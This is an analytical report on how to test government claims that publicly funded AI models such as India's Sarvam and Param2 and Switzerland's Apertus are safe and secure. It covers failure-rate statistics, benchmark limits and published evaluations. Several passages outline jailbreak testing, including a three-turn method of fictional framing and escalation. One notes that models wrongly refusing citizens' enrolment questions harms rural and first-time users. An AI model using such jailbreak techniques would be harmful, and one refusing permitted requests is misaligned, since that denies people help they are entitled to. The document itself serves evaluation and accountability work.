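# Testing government claims that publicly funded AI models are safe and secure

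## What a claim of safety and security says, and what counts as evidence

A publicly funded AI model is one for which a government provides all or a large part of the money or computing time used in training, whoever builds it. Most are large language models, which learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, translate, summarise documents or write code. India, Switzerland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have put public resources into such models. Governments often do this to serve national languages better and to depend less on foreign companies.

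Governments sometimes make promises about the AI models they fund. India's government, for example, has promised one that is safe, secure and affordable. Ministries, schools and hospitals may adopt a model because of such a promise, so it is reasonable to ask for assurance, which is justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evaluations, documents and independent checks. An evaluation is a test that produces a result, such as the share of harmful requests a model answers. But "safe and secure" is too vague to evaluate until someone specifies what it means for the model in question.

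### Turning the promise into a testable claim

A tester has to know which object the claim covers, which harm it rules out, how often that harm may still happen, and under what conditions.

A claim of safety and security may be about the bare model, which is a file of trained parameters, or the deployed system, which adds standing instructions, a website and usually a guardrail (a separate filter that screens the model's inputs or outputs). The two can have very different failure rates. Suppose a bare model answers 5% of harmful requests, and the guardrail catches nine in ten of those answers. The system then fails on 0.5% of harmful requests, but anyone who obtains the bare model can still get answers to 5%. This difference matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the guardrail stays on the original server. *Frontier AI Auditing*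 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, warns against abstraction errors, in which someone judges one component in isolation and treats the result as a verdict on the whole system.

A safety claim needs to name the harm it covers, because models avoid some harms better than others. A model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still invent drug doses, insult a minority or repeat someone's home address from its training data. Each of these harms needs its own test items and its own rule for what counts as a failure.

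A claim that a model is safe also implies a tolerated failure rate, even if nobody has written it down, because no finite number of tests can show that a failure never happens. One wrong answer in a hundred might be acceptable for a tool that suggests library books, but it would not be for one that advises on medicines.

The conditions cover who uses the system, in which languages, what tools the system has, and how hard users try to break it. A model that can only write text has fewer ways to do damage than one that can also send emails or run code. Ordinary use tests a model much less than an attack with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

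With these details filled in, the promise might be that the chatbot on the health ministry's website, with its guardrail on, gives a dangerous drug dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers when members of the public ask ordinary questions about medicines in any of four named languages. This example is invented, but a tester could test it and could prove it false.

State testing bodies call for the same discipline. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) as a guide for outside evaluators. It recommends that they decide why they are testing, exactly what they want to measure and what they are leaving out before they run any tests, and that they match real conditions of use as far as is practical. But the guide deals with automatically graded tests, mostly of what models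 can do. It excludes red teaming (testing in which people or programs try to make the model fail) and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way. Much of what the public would understand by "safe" falls in those excluded areas.

### Safety is a different property from security

Safety means that the model does not cause harm through its outputs or actions, in ordinary use or misuse. Security means that the model, its data and the system around it withstand attacks such as tampering, data theft or hostile instructions.

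A model can be safe without being secure, and the reverse. Suppose a tax-advice chatbot gives sound answers and refuses every request for help with fraud, but its operator keeps the model file and citizens' conversations on a poorly protected server. An intruder could copy the conversations, or replace the model with an altered version that sends refunds to the wrong account. The chatbot is safe but insecure, and no number of test questions would reveal the problem. A hospital model could instead be secure but unsafe. It might run on a sealed network, with strict access controls and a cryptographic check that nobody has altered the file, yet answer a nurse's ordinary question about a child's dose with the adult dose.

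The meanings of "safety" and "security" vary, which makes official statements harder to interpret. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes them by intent, treating unintended failures as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems, and notes that the *International AI Safety Report* also counts malicious use under safety. Jailbreaks fit both categories, since an attacker has defeated a defence (a security failure) and obtained harmful output (a safety failure). A government can reasonably put them under either heading, so long as it states which. But it can't offer a good score on refusing harmful questions as evidence that a model is "secure", because that word also covers servers, data and access rights, which need different tests by different people.

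### Grades of evidence

Evidence for a claim can be ranked by how much an outsider still has to take on trust.

An official's statement is the weakest evidence. It records the promise and shows who is accountable for it, but it doesn't rule out any flaw in the model, because the official could say the same thing whether the developer had tested the model extensively or not at all.

Unpublished tests by the developer are better evidence. If they took place, they rule out complete neglect, and probably the crudest failures too, since a developer who finds those will usually fix them. But an outsider still cannot rule out that the developer chose easy tests, scored them generously or withheld a bad result. Brundage and colleagues argue that third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has turned out in other industries. A public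 developer has no commercial rival to beat, but it faces political pressure to report good results when a minister has already made the claim in public.

A developer that publishes its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them risks being caught if it invents or misreports results. To repeat a test, others need the exact model version, the prompts, the settings and the scoring rule. If a publicly funded model has open weights, anyone can rerun the tests without asking permission. But repeating tests does not make up for choosing bad ones, or show whether the developer trained the model on the test questions.

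The developer doesn't choose the questions in independent tests after release, so these tests can expose a model that does well only on tests its developer picked. But the public is already using the model by then, and nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have downloaded it. Brundage and colleagues add that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

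The strongest grade is independent pre-release evaluation followed by monitoring. An outside body tests the model before the public can use it, so nobody launches it unaware of faults that a competent outsider would have found in the time available. Monitoring then covers later changes, as developers update models, swap guardrails and add tools. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Monitoring is limited for open-weight models, because the developer can watch its own website but not the copies on other people's machines.

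Deception is possible even at this grade. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", and auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the organisation under audit only at the highest. They consider the lowest level the best that current practice achieves and the upper two not yet feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have some stake in demand for audits, but the levels seem sound.

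This ranking orders results by who can check them, not by how good the test was. We may learn less from an independent institute's test of fifty questions than from a careful developer's test of five thousand. The number of questions needed can be calculated.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes one trial is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. If that second number is 5% or less, a clean run would be a surprising result for a model that bad. The tester can then state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. The condition is

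(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. Engineers use the same reasoning to certify equipment, and *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes it as a well-established technique for demonstrating a stated reliability at a stated confidence. Allowing one failure in the run raises the price by more than half:

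| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, no failures | Trials needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The 95% confidence level describes the testing method. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would still complete a 299-trial test without a failure about one time in twenty.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security vendor's research lab, applies this arithmetic to eight widely used evaluation suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520, so a run with no failures shows at best that the failure rate is below 0.57%. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts would still complete AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common harms but far too small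 for rare, catastrophic ones, which would require tens or hundreds of thousands of trials.

A ministry that calls its model "safer than" another needs much more testing to support the claim than one that claims a failure rate below 1%. Kaur calculates that if a new model has halved an old one's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

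The standard of proof should also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times worse than a needless delay, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. Before release, a run of trials without failures should shift the odds by a factor of 100 towards the model being acceptable. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "acceptable" means half that, this takes 915 trials. If "unsafe" means 0.1% and "acceptable" is again half, it takes 9,204.

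All of these figures assume independent trials, and testers often break that assumption without noticing. A tester who rewords each of 30 harmful requests ten ways and reports 300 trials overstates the evidence, because a model that refuses one wording of a request will probably refuse the next. In the extreme case, where the model always treats all ten wordings the same way, the tester has effectively run 30 trials, and seeing no failures only shows that the failure rate is below about 9.5%.

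Real cases lie in between, and survey statisticians' standard correction for them is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 prompts are equivalent to about 158 independent ones and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur cautions that putting the corrected count into the formula is an approximation, though the direction of the error is certain.

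When a test asks each question several times, the number of prompts that produced a failure does not show how many responses failed. Anthropic, a US developer, reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. As Kaur points out, the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The failure rate for individual responses, which are what users receive, therefore cannot be calculated from the published figures.

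Red teaming by a skilled person has to be counted differently. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run one campaign, which for Kaur is one trial. One campaign can still be strong evidence if the method breaks unsafe models much more often than acceptable ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure to break a model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, the same failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5. The usual published figure, the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output), is therefore hard to interpret alone. It helps to know how the same attack performs against a model that testers already know to be unsafe.

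The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled, however many trials are run. A thousand clean trials of direct requests in English don't establish the failure rate in Tamil, or when the same requests are presented as part of a story. A clean result on one distribution of prompts places no upper limit on failures under another unless someone can justify a link between them. Kaur compared two standard benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They are meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

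### What safety benchmarks measure

Most published safety scores come from benchmarks, which compare models using a fixed set of test items and a fixed scoring rule. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They searched major conferences in machine learning, language processing and fairness, and a preprint library, for papers that combined the word "benchmark" with terms such as safety, bias, privacy or red teaming, then filtered the results by hand. They classified the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing at around 160, but they continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each classification.

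They found that 170 of the 210 (81%) test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that researchers already anticipate, and only two look for failures nobody had foreseen. Of the 210, 143 (68%) rely on single exchanges, although people often come to a harmful request gradually over a conversation.

The scoring is cruder than safety engineers would accept. In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only measure is the share of passes and failures, so a rude remark counts the same as a workable bomb recipe. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Nearly all (198) acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Similarly, an older and broader survey by Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024, and only 16% used uncertainty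 estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

A score may also fail to measure any one thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that averages several benchmarks into one number. Four of its datasets appear to measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every item, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, so these datasets barely distinguished the models. The fourth, HarmBench, still did. Stewart and colleagues took the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items and tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which models passed which items. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best statistical model with one tendency had a prediction error of 0.322 (on a scale called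 log-loss, where lower is better). A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. The finding may not hold for other pools of models. Still, two models with the same HarmBench score can be weak on different kinds of request, and a buyer who sees only the total won't know which.

Even a meaningful score can be applied too broadly. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the broader set of similar questions. Claims to the public are nearly always about the broader set, where accuracy has wider error bars. Two models can differ on the benchmark's questions without differing detectably on the broader set.

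Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for benchmark developers. To improve coverage, developers should state their benchmark's blind spots, run open-ended searches for failures, and treat known machine-learning problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems. To assess risk, they should weight failure rates by how often each kind of request occurs in practice, justify their severity scales, and report uncertainty with an added safety margin. For measurement, they should define each harm and say whose values define it, record exact versions and settings, draw test items from real use, and keep revising the benchmark with the people it concerns.

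Weighting a model's failure rates by how often people make each kind of request can considerably change how the risks compare. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, refused 95% of hateful or toxic requests and 81% of sexual ones in one benchmark. Sexual requests made up about 5.9% of a large collection of real chatbot conversations, against 0.14% for hateful ones. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the request is gives about 115 sexual outputs and about 0.7 hateful ones per 10,000 queries. (A table in the paper's main text swaps the results for sexual content and violence; the appendix reports them correctly.) Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative rather than precise because the conversations are not a representative sample.

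Yu and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for asserting that a deployed system is safe. Kaur objects to the stronger view, held by some critics, that benchmarks are close to worthless. These two positions can be reconciled. If a model passes all 400 independent prompts in a test, that establishes that it fails less than about 0.75% of the time on prompts of that kind, under that scoring rule. Yu and colleagues object to concluding from such a result that the system is safe, because that requires evidence about real users and real consequences that the benchmark doesn't contain. Someone has to supply that evidence separately, for example in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

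## India's promise of a safe, secure and affordable model

On 30 January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced in New Delhi that India would soon launch its own AI model. The official account, the Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025), describes the model as indigenous and "safe & secure", to be offered "at an affordable cost". According to the account, Vaishnaw hoped the model would be ready within six months. The opening summary gives "later this year" for several models, and a later passage gives 8 to 10 months.

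The announcement was part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the government had approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion). Most of the release concerns computing. Cloud companies had offered the Mission 18,693 GPUs, the chips used to train language models, and the government would subsidise their use by startups, researchers and public agencies.

The release contains much less about safety. The government called safety a top priority, announced an AI Safety Institute and listed eight research projects on subjects such as bias and privacy. It also claimed that the model would meet Indian needs while "eliminating biases", but it did not name any test that the model would have to pass. Vaishnaw said that DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model that had drawn worldwide attention that month, could run on Indian servers after security checks. The release contains no such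 condition for the Indian model.

### What the price covers

The promise of affordability was that computing for India's model would cost less than ₹100 per GPU per hour after a 40% government subsidy, against $2.50 to $3 for "global models". Vaishnaw gave parliament the underlying figures a week later, in *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), published by his ministry, MeitY. The average bid was ₹115.85 an hour across all the chips on offer and ₹150 for the more powerful ones. The subsidy would reduce the ₹150 to ₹90.

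The computing price of "less than ₹100" was itself an average. *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a parallel release from the ministry (MeitY), promises a subsidy of "upto 40%" and lists the lowest bid for each type of chip. One version of Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models, cost ₹170 an hour on demand, or ₹102 with the full subsidy. Another version cost ₹252, or about ₹151 with the subsidy. Reserving the cheaper version for a year reduced its price to ₹130 an hour, or ₹78 with the subsidy. The comparison with foreign prices also uses a subsidised rate for India and an unsubsidised one for other countries, although Indian computing looks cheap even without the subsidy, since ₹150 was about $1.70 at the exchange rate of the time.

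Some news reports presented this as the price of the model. The Week dropped the word "computation" and reported that India's AI model would cost less than ₹100 an hour. The news agency IANS, in *India likely to launch its own safe, affordable AI model*, gave the figure once as a price per GPU and once as the cost of the model.

The cost of building a model depends on how many chips the developer uses and for how long, as well as on the hourly rate. For example, a hypothetical training run on 1,000 GPUs for 100 days takes 2.4 million GPU-hours, which at ₹90 an hour comes to ₹21.6 crore. A run ten times as large costs ten times as much at the same rate. Salaries, data and failed attempts add to the cost, and taxpayers still pay the subsidised share. The hourly rate also doesn't show what a school or hospital will pay to use the finished model.

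The target price of ₹100 an hour for computing time is a poor guide to the cost of testing. Tests use some computing time, but they also need people who can write realistic prompts in each language, judge the answers and try to break the system. A government could meet the target without spending anything on these people.

### From one promised model to twelve funded teams

The ministry opened a call for proposals on the day of the announcement. It offered grants and computing credits, to be released as teams reached agreed milestones, and investment in return for shares. Assessors would look at each team's skills, technical approach, timetable, proposed uses, ability to grow, finances and ethical compliance. Ethical compliance meant obeying India's data protection and information technology laws and having strategies to reduce bias. The published criteria did not include red teaming, a maximum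 failure rate or an outside test before release.

The government had received 506 proposals by 30 April 2025, according to NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division. It had already chosen its first team, the Bengaluru startup Sarvam AI, on 26 April. Three more startups followed on 30 May, when the pool of subsidised chips passed 34,000, according to Digital India's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* reports that eight more teams joined in September, bringing the total to twelve.

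The largest award went to BharatGen, a non-profit consortium of AI laboratories at nine institutes. The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay set up the consortium in December 2024. It received ₹1,058.82 crore, about a tenth of the Mission's budget, according to Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. Sarvam's support, in money and computing time, totals ₹246.72 crore, or roughly $28 million, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026). Sarvam had also raised more than $50 million from other sources, including venture capital firms, so the state has funded a large part of its work but not all of it.

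The first language models from these teams appeared at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, nearly 13 months after the announcement and later than all three deadlines. Sarvam launched two models it had trained from scratch in India, Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, with about 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen launched Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model intended for government departments to use in education, agriculture and other public services. Forbes India's *Five new sovereign AI models signal India's bold leap at AI Summit* also describes an 8-billion-parameter model for teaching in Hindi from Tech Mahindra, an IT services company, and two voice models from the startup Gnani.ai.

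One of Gnani's models can clone a person's voice in 12 Indian languages from less than ten seconds of audio. A criminal could use it to impersonate a relative or a bank official. Testers would not find this danger by typing questions to a chatbot. The launch coverage includes a score for how natural the model's speech sounds, but that score doesn't measure whether the company has made impersonation difficult.

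Avataar AI, another funded team, has since released Varya, a video generator adapted from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. In July 2026 Sarvam announced a platform with new models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, on which banks, government bodies and startups can build their own systems. ANI (2026) reported in *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* that general availability would come in late 2026. Testing the promise of one safe model therefore now means testing many models and the products that other organisations build on them.

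### Safety evidence for the released models

The developers have published more about what their models can do than about how they fail. When Sarvam introduced its 30B model, the company compared it with foreign models on mathematics and computer code, according to Outlook Business. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 note on Sarvam covers the company's products and government customers but mentions no safety test.

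The fullest independent survey is *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026). Agarwal is a senior official at the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, and is a customer of Sarvam. Agarwal and Jain looked for published scores in eight areas of capability, including reasoning, coding and Indian languages. Of the twelve funded teams, only Sarvam had published scores across several areas. BharatGen had published a few. According to the survey's text, the other ten had published none, although its table lists limited results for Avataar.

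Sarvam-105B's reported scores are strong on older tests and much weaker on newer ones. It scored 90.6 out of 100 on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which the best models score near the maximum, but 11.2 on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, where a foreign model in a similar class scored 46.0. These scores measure ability. A more able model may be safer in some respects, such as getting fewer drug doses wrong, but more dangerous in others, such as writing better malware. No Indian model in the survey had a published score on tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. Such scores would help to estimate how much a model could help a criminal, although they would not show whether the model itself withstands attack.

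Agarwal and Jain excluded safety from their survey, so it doesn't show whether the developers' own documents contain safety results. Sarvam-30B has a model card, which is a developer's public description of a model and its tests, and Sarvam has published a technical post on both its models. Searches of research preprints up to October 2026 found no outside safety tests of Sarvam-30B, Sarvam-105B or Param2, though a customer may have run one privately.

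| Model | Published scores for ability | Tests in Indian languages that the developer reports | Outside safety tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B | Several areas | IndiVibe (which answers people prefer) | None |
| Sarvam-30B | Several areas | IndiVibe; MILU (language understanding) | None |
| Param2 | Limited | Six, on knowledge, reading and reasoning | None |

The language column shows that the three models have no Indian-language test in common, which makes these results hard to compare. The tests also measure understanding and knowledge rather than safety. Agarwal and Jain give the field zero out of two for independent verification.

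### What tests of older models can and cannot show

Outsiders have tested earlier Sarvam models. *BharatBBQ* (2025) measured social stereotypes in eight languages, using questions that a biased model tends to answer with a stereotype. Sarvam-1 had bias scores between 0.29 and 0.46, depending on the language and the form of the instructions. Its successor, Sarvam-M, scored between 0.16 and 0.27. This is an improvement, but it falls short of "eliminating biases". The results also vary by language. In the simplest setup, with English instructions, Sarvam-M scored 0.17 in Tamil and 0.27 in Odia.

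The closest thing to an official safety test is *Inspect India Evals* (July 2026), a paper that lists MeitY as its author and names no individuals. It presents a free set of six tests, built on software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and applies them to five open-weight models, including the 24-billion-parameter Sarvam-M. It does not test either of the Sarvam models launched under the Mission.

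The tests cover harms that matter in India and that foreign benchmarks miss. One checks for caste stereotypes. Another covers public digital services such as Aadhaar and the national payment system, UPI. A model fails if it explains how to fool an Aadhaar check, but also if it refuses to tell a citizen how to enrol. Such refusals do the most harm to rural, elderly and first-time users. A third test tries jailbreaks over three turns of conversation, in English and six Indian languages. The attacker sets up a fictional scene, makes the harmful request more pressing, and then tries to extract the answer.

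Sarvam-M refused 100% of direct harmful requests, handled 100% of the questions on public services correctly and resisted 80% of the jailbreaks. Each percentage is based on five samples. By the formula for runs without failures, five passes out of five rule out only a failure rate above 45%, at 95% confidence. Since one of the five jailbreaks succeeded, their true success rate could be as high as about 66%. Five samples also cannot cover five languages and a range of harms, or show that the model is equally safe in each language.

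The scoring adds further doubt. When keyword matching could not settle how to score an answer, copies of Llama 3.1 8B graded it. This small model was also one of the five under test and had the lowest average score. All five models refused every direct harmful request, so that test did not distinguish between them. The paper's summary gives Sarvam-M and Google's Gemma 2 an equal 80% on a combined "India Fairness Index", but the results table gives them 76.6% and 83.1%.

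The paper describes the exercise as a pilot and its figures as indicative, and it recommends at least 50 samples per test. But even 50 passes out of 50 would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 6%. The paper's useful contribution is its set of tests, which anyone with a suitable computer could now run on the funded models at a larger scale.

Other researchers have shown that larger tests are feasible. *IndicJR* (2026) put about 45,000 prompts to each of 12 models, including the older Sarvam 1 Base, to measure how well they resisted jailbreaks in South Asian languages. For *IndicSafe* (2026), native speakers translated safety prompts into 12 languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers in total, and bilingual reviewers checked 50 to 100 prompts in each. In mid-2026 Shaastra, IIT Madras's magazine, reported that the institute's AI4Bharat laboratory was building another set of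 tests for Indian uses and would release it soon. Sarvam had promised in Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* to release its subsidised models under open licences, which would let outsiders run any of these tests on them.

### What "secure" has come to mean

Sarvam presents running its models inside India as a security advantage, Hindustan Times' *Sarvam rivals ChatGPT, Claude with AI models customised for India* reports. The government describes Sarvam's work for Aadhaar in similar terms, saying that a custom system in ten languages will run on the identity authority's own premises and alert staff to fraud.

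Hosting the Aadhaar system in India prevents a foreign company from cutting off the service or holding citizens' conversations on its own servers, but it does not prove that the system is secure. An intruder can break into a server in Bengaluru as well as one in Virginia, and a fraudster can give a voice assistant hostile instructions over an ordinary phone line. To show that the system is secure, the government would need attack tests, reviews of who has access to it and checks that nobody has altered the model.

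### The IndiaAI Safety Institute and the "techno-legal" approach

The IndiaAI Safety Institute was the main institutional safety measure in the January 2025 announcement. It has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which the IndiaAI Mission hosts the hub and universities, research bodies and companies join to carry out projects. Its task is to work with them and with ministries on "safety, security and trust", through research on Indian data and conditions.

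Neither January release gives the institute its own budget or staff, or the power to demand access to a model, publish a result against a developer's wishes or delay a launch. The eight research projects are mostly about methods. IIT Jodhpur is studying how to make a model forget selected information, and IIT Roorkee is working on synthetic data that reduces bias. Four others come closer to testing: a fairness certification process, an auditing toolkit that involves citizens, a framework for assessing the risks of language models in use, and work on learning methods that withstand attacks. A second call for projects covered stress-testing tools, watermarks and deepfake detection. These tools could help a tester, but searches found no published evaluation by the institute of Sarvam's models, Param2 or any other model that the Mission funded.

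Even if the institute did test the models, it would have a conflict of interest, because it is part of the programme that chose and funded the developers, and a bad result would reflect badly on that programme. Officials could reduce this conflict by giving the institute a separate budget and requiring it to publish its results, or by hiring outside testers and letting them publish without approval.

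Vaishnaw called the institute's approach "techno-legal". The release does not define the term, but broadly it means using law alongside technical tools, such as watermarks that help to identify AI-made videos and auditing tools that check systems for bias. India has not passed a general AI law. The ministry's November 2025 governance guidelines favour existing laws and voluntary measures, and the Safe and Trusted part of the Mission funds self-assessment checklists as well as tools.

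Supporters think this suits India. In *Samaj, Sarkar, Bazaar*, a case study for the Stimson Center, a US think tank, Elias argues that the 2023 data protection law, the Mission's safety programme and the institute together balance innovation with ethical oversight. Professor Ravindran, who led the safety working group at the February 2026 summit, argued on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that it would have been a mistake to open a summit in the Global South by discussing the risk of human extinction when AI could improve health care, schooling and public services for hundreds of millions of people. He rejects the charge that the summit neglected safety, saying that more than 60% of its events dealt with safety, trust or international cooperation, and that his group produced a shared collection of benchmarks and other testing resources.

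India's approach also makes practical sense, because small developers would struggle with rules written for the richest companies, and tests designed in India are more likely to catch caste bias or Aadhaar fraud. But testing tools only produce evidence when someone uses them and publishes the results. The summit declaration encouraged companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency, safety research and multilingual evaluation, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies (2026) in Singapore. Companies can decline to make these commitments, or quietly drop them, without breaking any rule.

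Agarwal and Jain warn that India's approach, which they describe as relatively light-touch and led by individual sectors, may leave each sector with its own evaluation practices and no way to compare results. They propose requiring scores on a minimum set of benchmarks for models that receive substantial public computing support. The test conditions would be published, at least some results would be independently tested, and models would be tested again when they change. Their proposal concerns capability, but the same rules would work for safety tests. They also suggest that a national framework should eventually cover safety and include trials in real use.

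This proposal seems compatible with the government's wish to avoid a heavy AI law, because a ministry can attach conditions to its own grants without Parliament having to regulate every developer.

### What a checkable promise would have looked like

In its January announcement, the government did not specify any of the four things a tester needs to know. It referred to "the Indian AI model", although it was inviting many teams to build models and others would build services on top of them. The only harm it explicitly ruled out was bias. It promised to eliminate bias, which implies a failure rate of zero, and no number of tests can establish that. It described the conditions of use only by mentioning Indian languages and several groups of users, without specifying which languages, which uses or how determined an attacker the model should withstand.

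A vague promise was perhaps unavoidable in January 2025, when nobody had yet chosen the developers. The government could still have promised a procedure: that no funded model would go into public service until an outside body had tested it and published the results. By February 2026, with models and customers in place, it could have been much more specific. For the Aadhaar service, an invented version might read:

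"Before Sarvam's system answers the public, an outside body will test the complete system, with its guardrail on, in each of its ten languages. In every language, the system will give usable help with fewer than 1 in 100 direct requests to commit identity fraud, and refuse fewer than 1 in 20 ordinary questions about enrolment. The testers will publish the results for each language before launch."

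To support the first figure at 95% confidence, the testers would need 299 independent fraud requests in each language without a failure, or 2,990 in all. The second figure would need at least 59 ordinary questions in each language, or 590 in all, also without a failure. These 3,580 prompts would cover only direct requests about one kind of fraud. Jailbreaks and security would each need a separate claim. The security claim could be that a hired team, given a stated number of days and level of access, failed to obtain citizens' records or alter the model. "Affordable" could have been defined as a maximum price for a given amount of use by a public agency, including the cost of testing.

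The ministry could have enforced such terms by making the final milestone payment conditional on publication of these results.

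## Switzerland's Apertus: a public model with published safety tests

Switzerland's publicly funded model, Apertus, came with far more published safety evidence than India's models. EPFL and ETH Zurich, the country's two federal institutes of technology, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, describes training it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. The main training run used around 6 million GPU-hours on CSCS's public supercomputer, little enough to keep the model below the computing threshold for extra duties under EU law.

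### What full openness lets outsiders check

Apertus is a fully open model, meaning its developers published the training data and code as well as the trained parameters. Outsiders can only send prompts to a closed model and read the answers. With Apertus, they can also check whether a particular website is in the training data, rerun the filters that removed unwanted text, and search for benchmark questions the model might have seen in training. The team also released copies of the model saved during training, so researchers can find out when a fault first appeared.

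Some outsiders have used this material. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin scored the public summary of the training data in *Apertus* (2026). It gave the summary's general information section 47.62 out of 100 for clarity, and gave the same mark to the summary for the next version in *Apertus v1.5* (2026).

But full openness doesn't make everything checkable. Repeating the training would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, so outsiders have to trust that the published data and code produced the published model. They also can't tell from the training data how the finished model will behave, so they still need to test it.

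### Filtering the training data

The team's first safety measure was to remove text from the training data. Even users who strip an open-weight model of its refusals cannot easily extract information it never learned.

One filter removed text from websites whose owners had left instructions telling AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The team collected these instructions in January 2025 from up to two million of the largest web domains, and applied them even to text that had been copied years earlier. The filter removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest.

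Another filter replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. It matched patterns, so it would miss a name, a street address or a medical history written in ordinary sentences. The team didn't apply it to mathematics and code, where it produced too many false alarms.

To remove toxic text, the team trained classifiers in nine languages and discarded the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each. The training examples covered violence, abuse and prejudice about race, gender, religion and disability, so the filter would catch a racist rant more readily than a calm chemistry lesson about a poison. It also did not cover most of the 1,811 languages.

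### The memorisation test

A language model can repeat its training text word for word, which may expose private information or infringe copyright. Hernández-Cano and colleagues reduced this risk with a method called Goldfish loss. The method skipped about 2% of the tokens the model would otherwise have learned to predict, so the model was never trained to predict the whole passage. Whether a token was skipped depended on the 50 tokens before it, so identical copies of a passage had the same gaps.

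To test this, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating each one between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the trained model the start of a passage and compared its continuation with the real one using Rouge-L, a similarity score on which an exact copy scores 1 and unrelated book passages score about 0.18. Average scores stayed near 0.18 even for passages that the model had seen 128 times. Repetitive loops in the model's output could also have lowered the scores, so the team repeated the test with settings that prevented loops and got the same result.

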